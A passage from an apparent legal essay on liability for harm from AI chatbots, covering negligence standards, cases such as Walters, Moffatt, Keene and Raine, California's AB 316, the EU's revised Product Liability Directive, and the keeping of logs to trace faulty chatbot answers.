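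### Fault when no employee saw the text

Defamation law developed around editors, who can check whether a sentence is true before printing it. Nobody at OpenAI read ChatGPT's sentence about Walters before Riehl did, so a court cannot ask what an employee believed about it. The court has to look at decisions people made before or after ChatGPT generated the sentence.

One possibility is to ask whether the developer skipped a precaution that was worth its cost. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a defendant is negligent if

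B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year that accuse a named person of a crime, and 1% of them are false. A filter that blocks accusations without a source would cost $2 million a year and stop 8,000 of the 10,000 false ones. If each does $1,000 of harm on average, the filter prevents $8 million of harm, and leaving it out is negligent. If most readers are as sceptical as Riehl and the average harm is $100, it prevents only $800,000, and a reasonable company could do without it.

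The figures are invented, but they illustrate the kind of evidence Walters would have needed. He had to identify a precaution, and OpenAI held most of the information about which precautions were available, what they cost and how well they worked. Missing evidence about care counted against the airline in *Moffatt* and against the claimant in *Walters*.

Keene relies on what Google did after the false output appeared. He says he complained several times from May 2025, that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI, and that in June 2026 an Overview still described him as serving a life sentence. If that is true, people at Google knew about the false claim, even if no one had reviewed it beforehand. This argument is strongest where Google repeated a claim he had already reported. His lawsuit also covers different statements about drugs and guns, and a warning about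 one falsehood does not obviously put a company on notice of another.

A company's software may also have detected a danger that no employee reviewed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but the company did not step in. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If the allegation about the flags is right, OpenAI would struggle to defend the lack of human review by saying that nobody could have known which conversations to read.

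### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument, as the tribunal understood it, would be a clear example of that defense.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) give a reason for such a rule in *The accountability vacuum*. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can carry out steps without a prompt for each one, while philosophers use the word for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. A company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous" behaviour invokes the second meaning, which draws attention away from the people who chose the system's training, permissions and deployment.

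AB 316 bars companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm, but it does not make them automatically liable. They can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law would not have helped Walters, because OpenAI won on disclaimers, care and lack of harm without blaming ChatGPT's autonomy. It also leaves open how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, each of whom may blame the other.

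### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps claimants more, but only for certain kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless.

| Harm | Example | Does the directive cover it? |
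|---|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or a medically recognised psychological injury | Sewell Setzer's death | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Loss of money alone | Moffatt's fare | No |
| Damage to reputation | The accusation against Walters | No |

The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. According to its introductory text, information is not a product, so European courts may have to distinguish between an app's design and its chatbots' output, much as Conway did.

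The most important change for AI cases concerns evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply with the order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

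Suppose a teenager in Lyon is diagnosed with depression after months of using a companion app released in 2027. The parents have the messages on the phone and a psychiatrist's report. A court might find their claim plausible enough to order the company to hand over its safety tests and its records on age checks. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the app was not defective.

The parents would still have to connect the defect to the depression, which can have many causes. Under the directive, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The presumptions resemble what the tribunal did when Air Canada failed to provide the fare, but the directive makes the consequence a rule instead of leaving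 it to the judge.

A directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict that defence, which could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to apply the older law and interpret it in line with the new rules as far as they can.

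Parties may also dispute which law applies to older chatbots. A model on the market before the deadline stays under the previous rules unless the company substantially modifies it. Developers update their models often, so the answer could depend on the date and content of each update.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 as a companion law for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. The Commission has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note. This is a loss for people misled or defamed by a chatbot, but a limited one, because the disclosure rule would not have covered a refund assistant, which is not a high-risk system. They depend on national law, under which the two publishers in Munich won.

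### When the responsible company lacks the logs

A duty to explain is of little use if the company cannot work out what happened. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that build AI into their services often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents, or the settings that shaped the result.

Suppose an airline replaces its chatbot with one that runs on a developer's model, and a software supplier connects the model to the airline's fare pages. A customer gets a wrong answer about refunds in March and sues in October. The airline's log contains the question and the answer, and that is enough for the customer to win, as a screenshot was for Moffatt. The airline now wants to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, so that it can prevent a repeat and recover its money from whoever was at fault.

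There are at least three plausible explanations, and each would put the blame on a different company. The system may have retrieved an old fare page that the airline forgot to delete. The supplier may have shortened the model's instructions and dropped the one to check the date of travel. Or the developer may have updated the model in February, and the new version may have misread a page that the old one handled correctly.

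Asking the chatbot the same question again in October would not settle it, because the page, the instructions and the model may have changed since March. The airline would need the supplier's record of the chatbot's instructions and the developer's record of which version of the model was running. The airline may have no contractual right to see either record, and the supplier may never have kept one.

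Courts can force a developer to hand over its records. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes how a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright dispute. Large copyright holders can afford to litigate for such records, but someone in Moffatt's position, claiming $880 without a lawyer, cannot. An airline would be unlikely to think it worthwhile over one refund.

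Disclosure rules do not solve the problem either, since a court can only order a company to produce evidence it has, which could reward companies for keeping fewer records. The EU's presumption for excessively difficult cases may reduce this incentive, because it might help a claimant who cannot prove a defect for lack of records, but it applies only to the harms the directive covers. The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but that again leaves out the refund chatbot.

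The airline can best protect itself by preparing before anything goes wrong. It could store the retrieved pages, the instructions and the model's version number with every answer, and require its suppliers to keep matching records for as long as customers can sue. Because those records would contain customers' personal information, the airline would also have to restrict access to them and delete them when that period ends.
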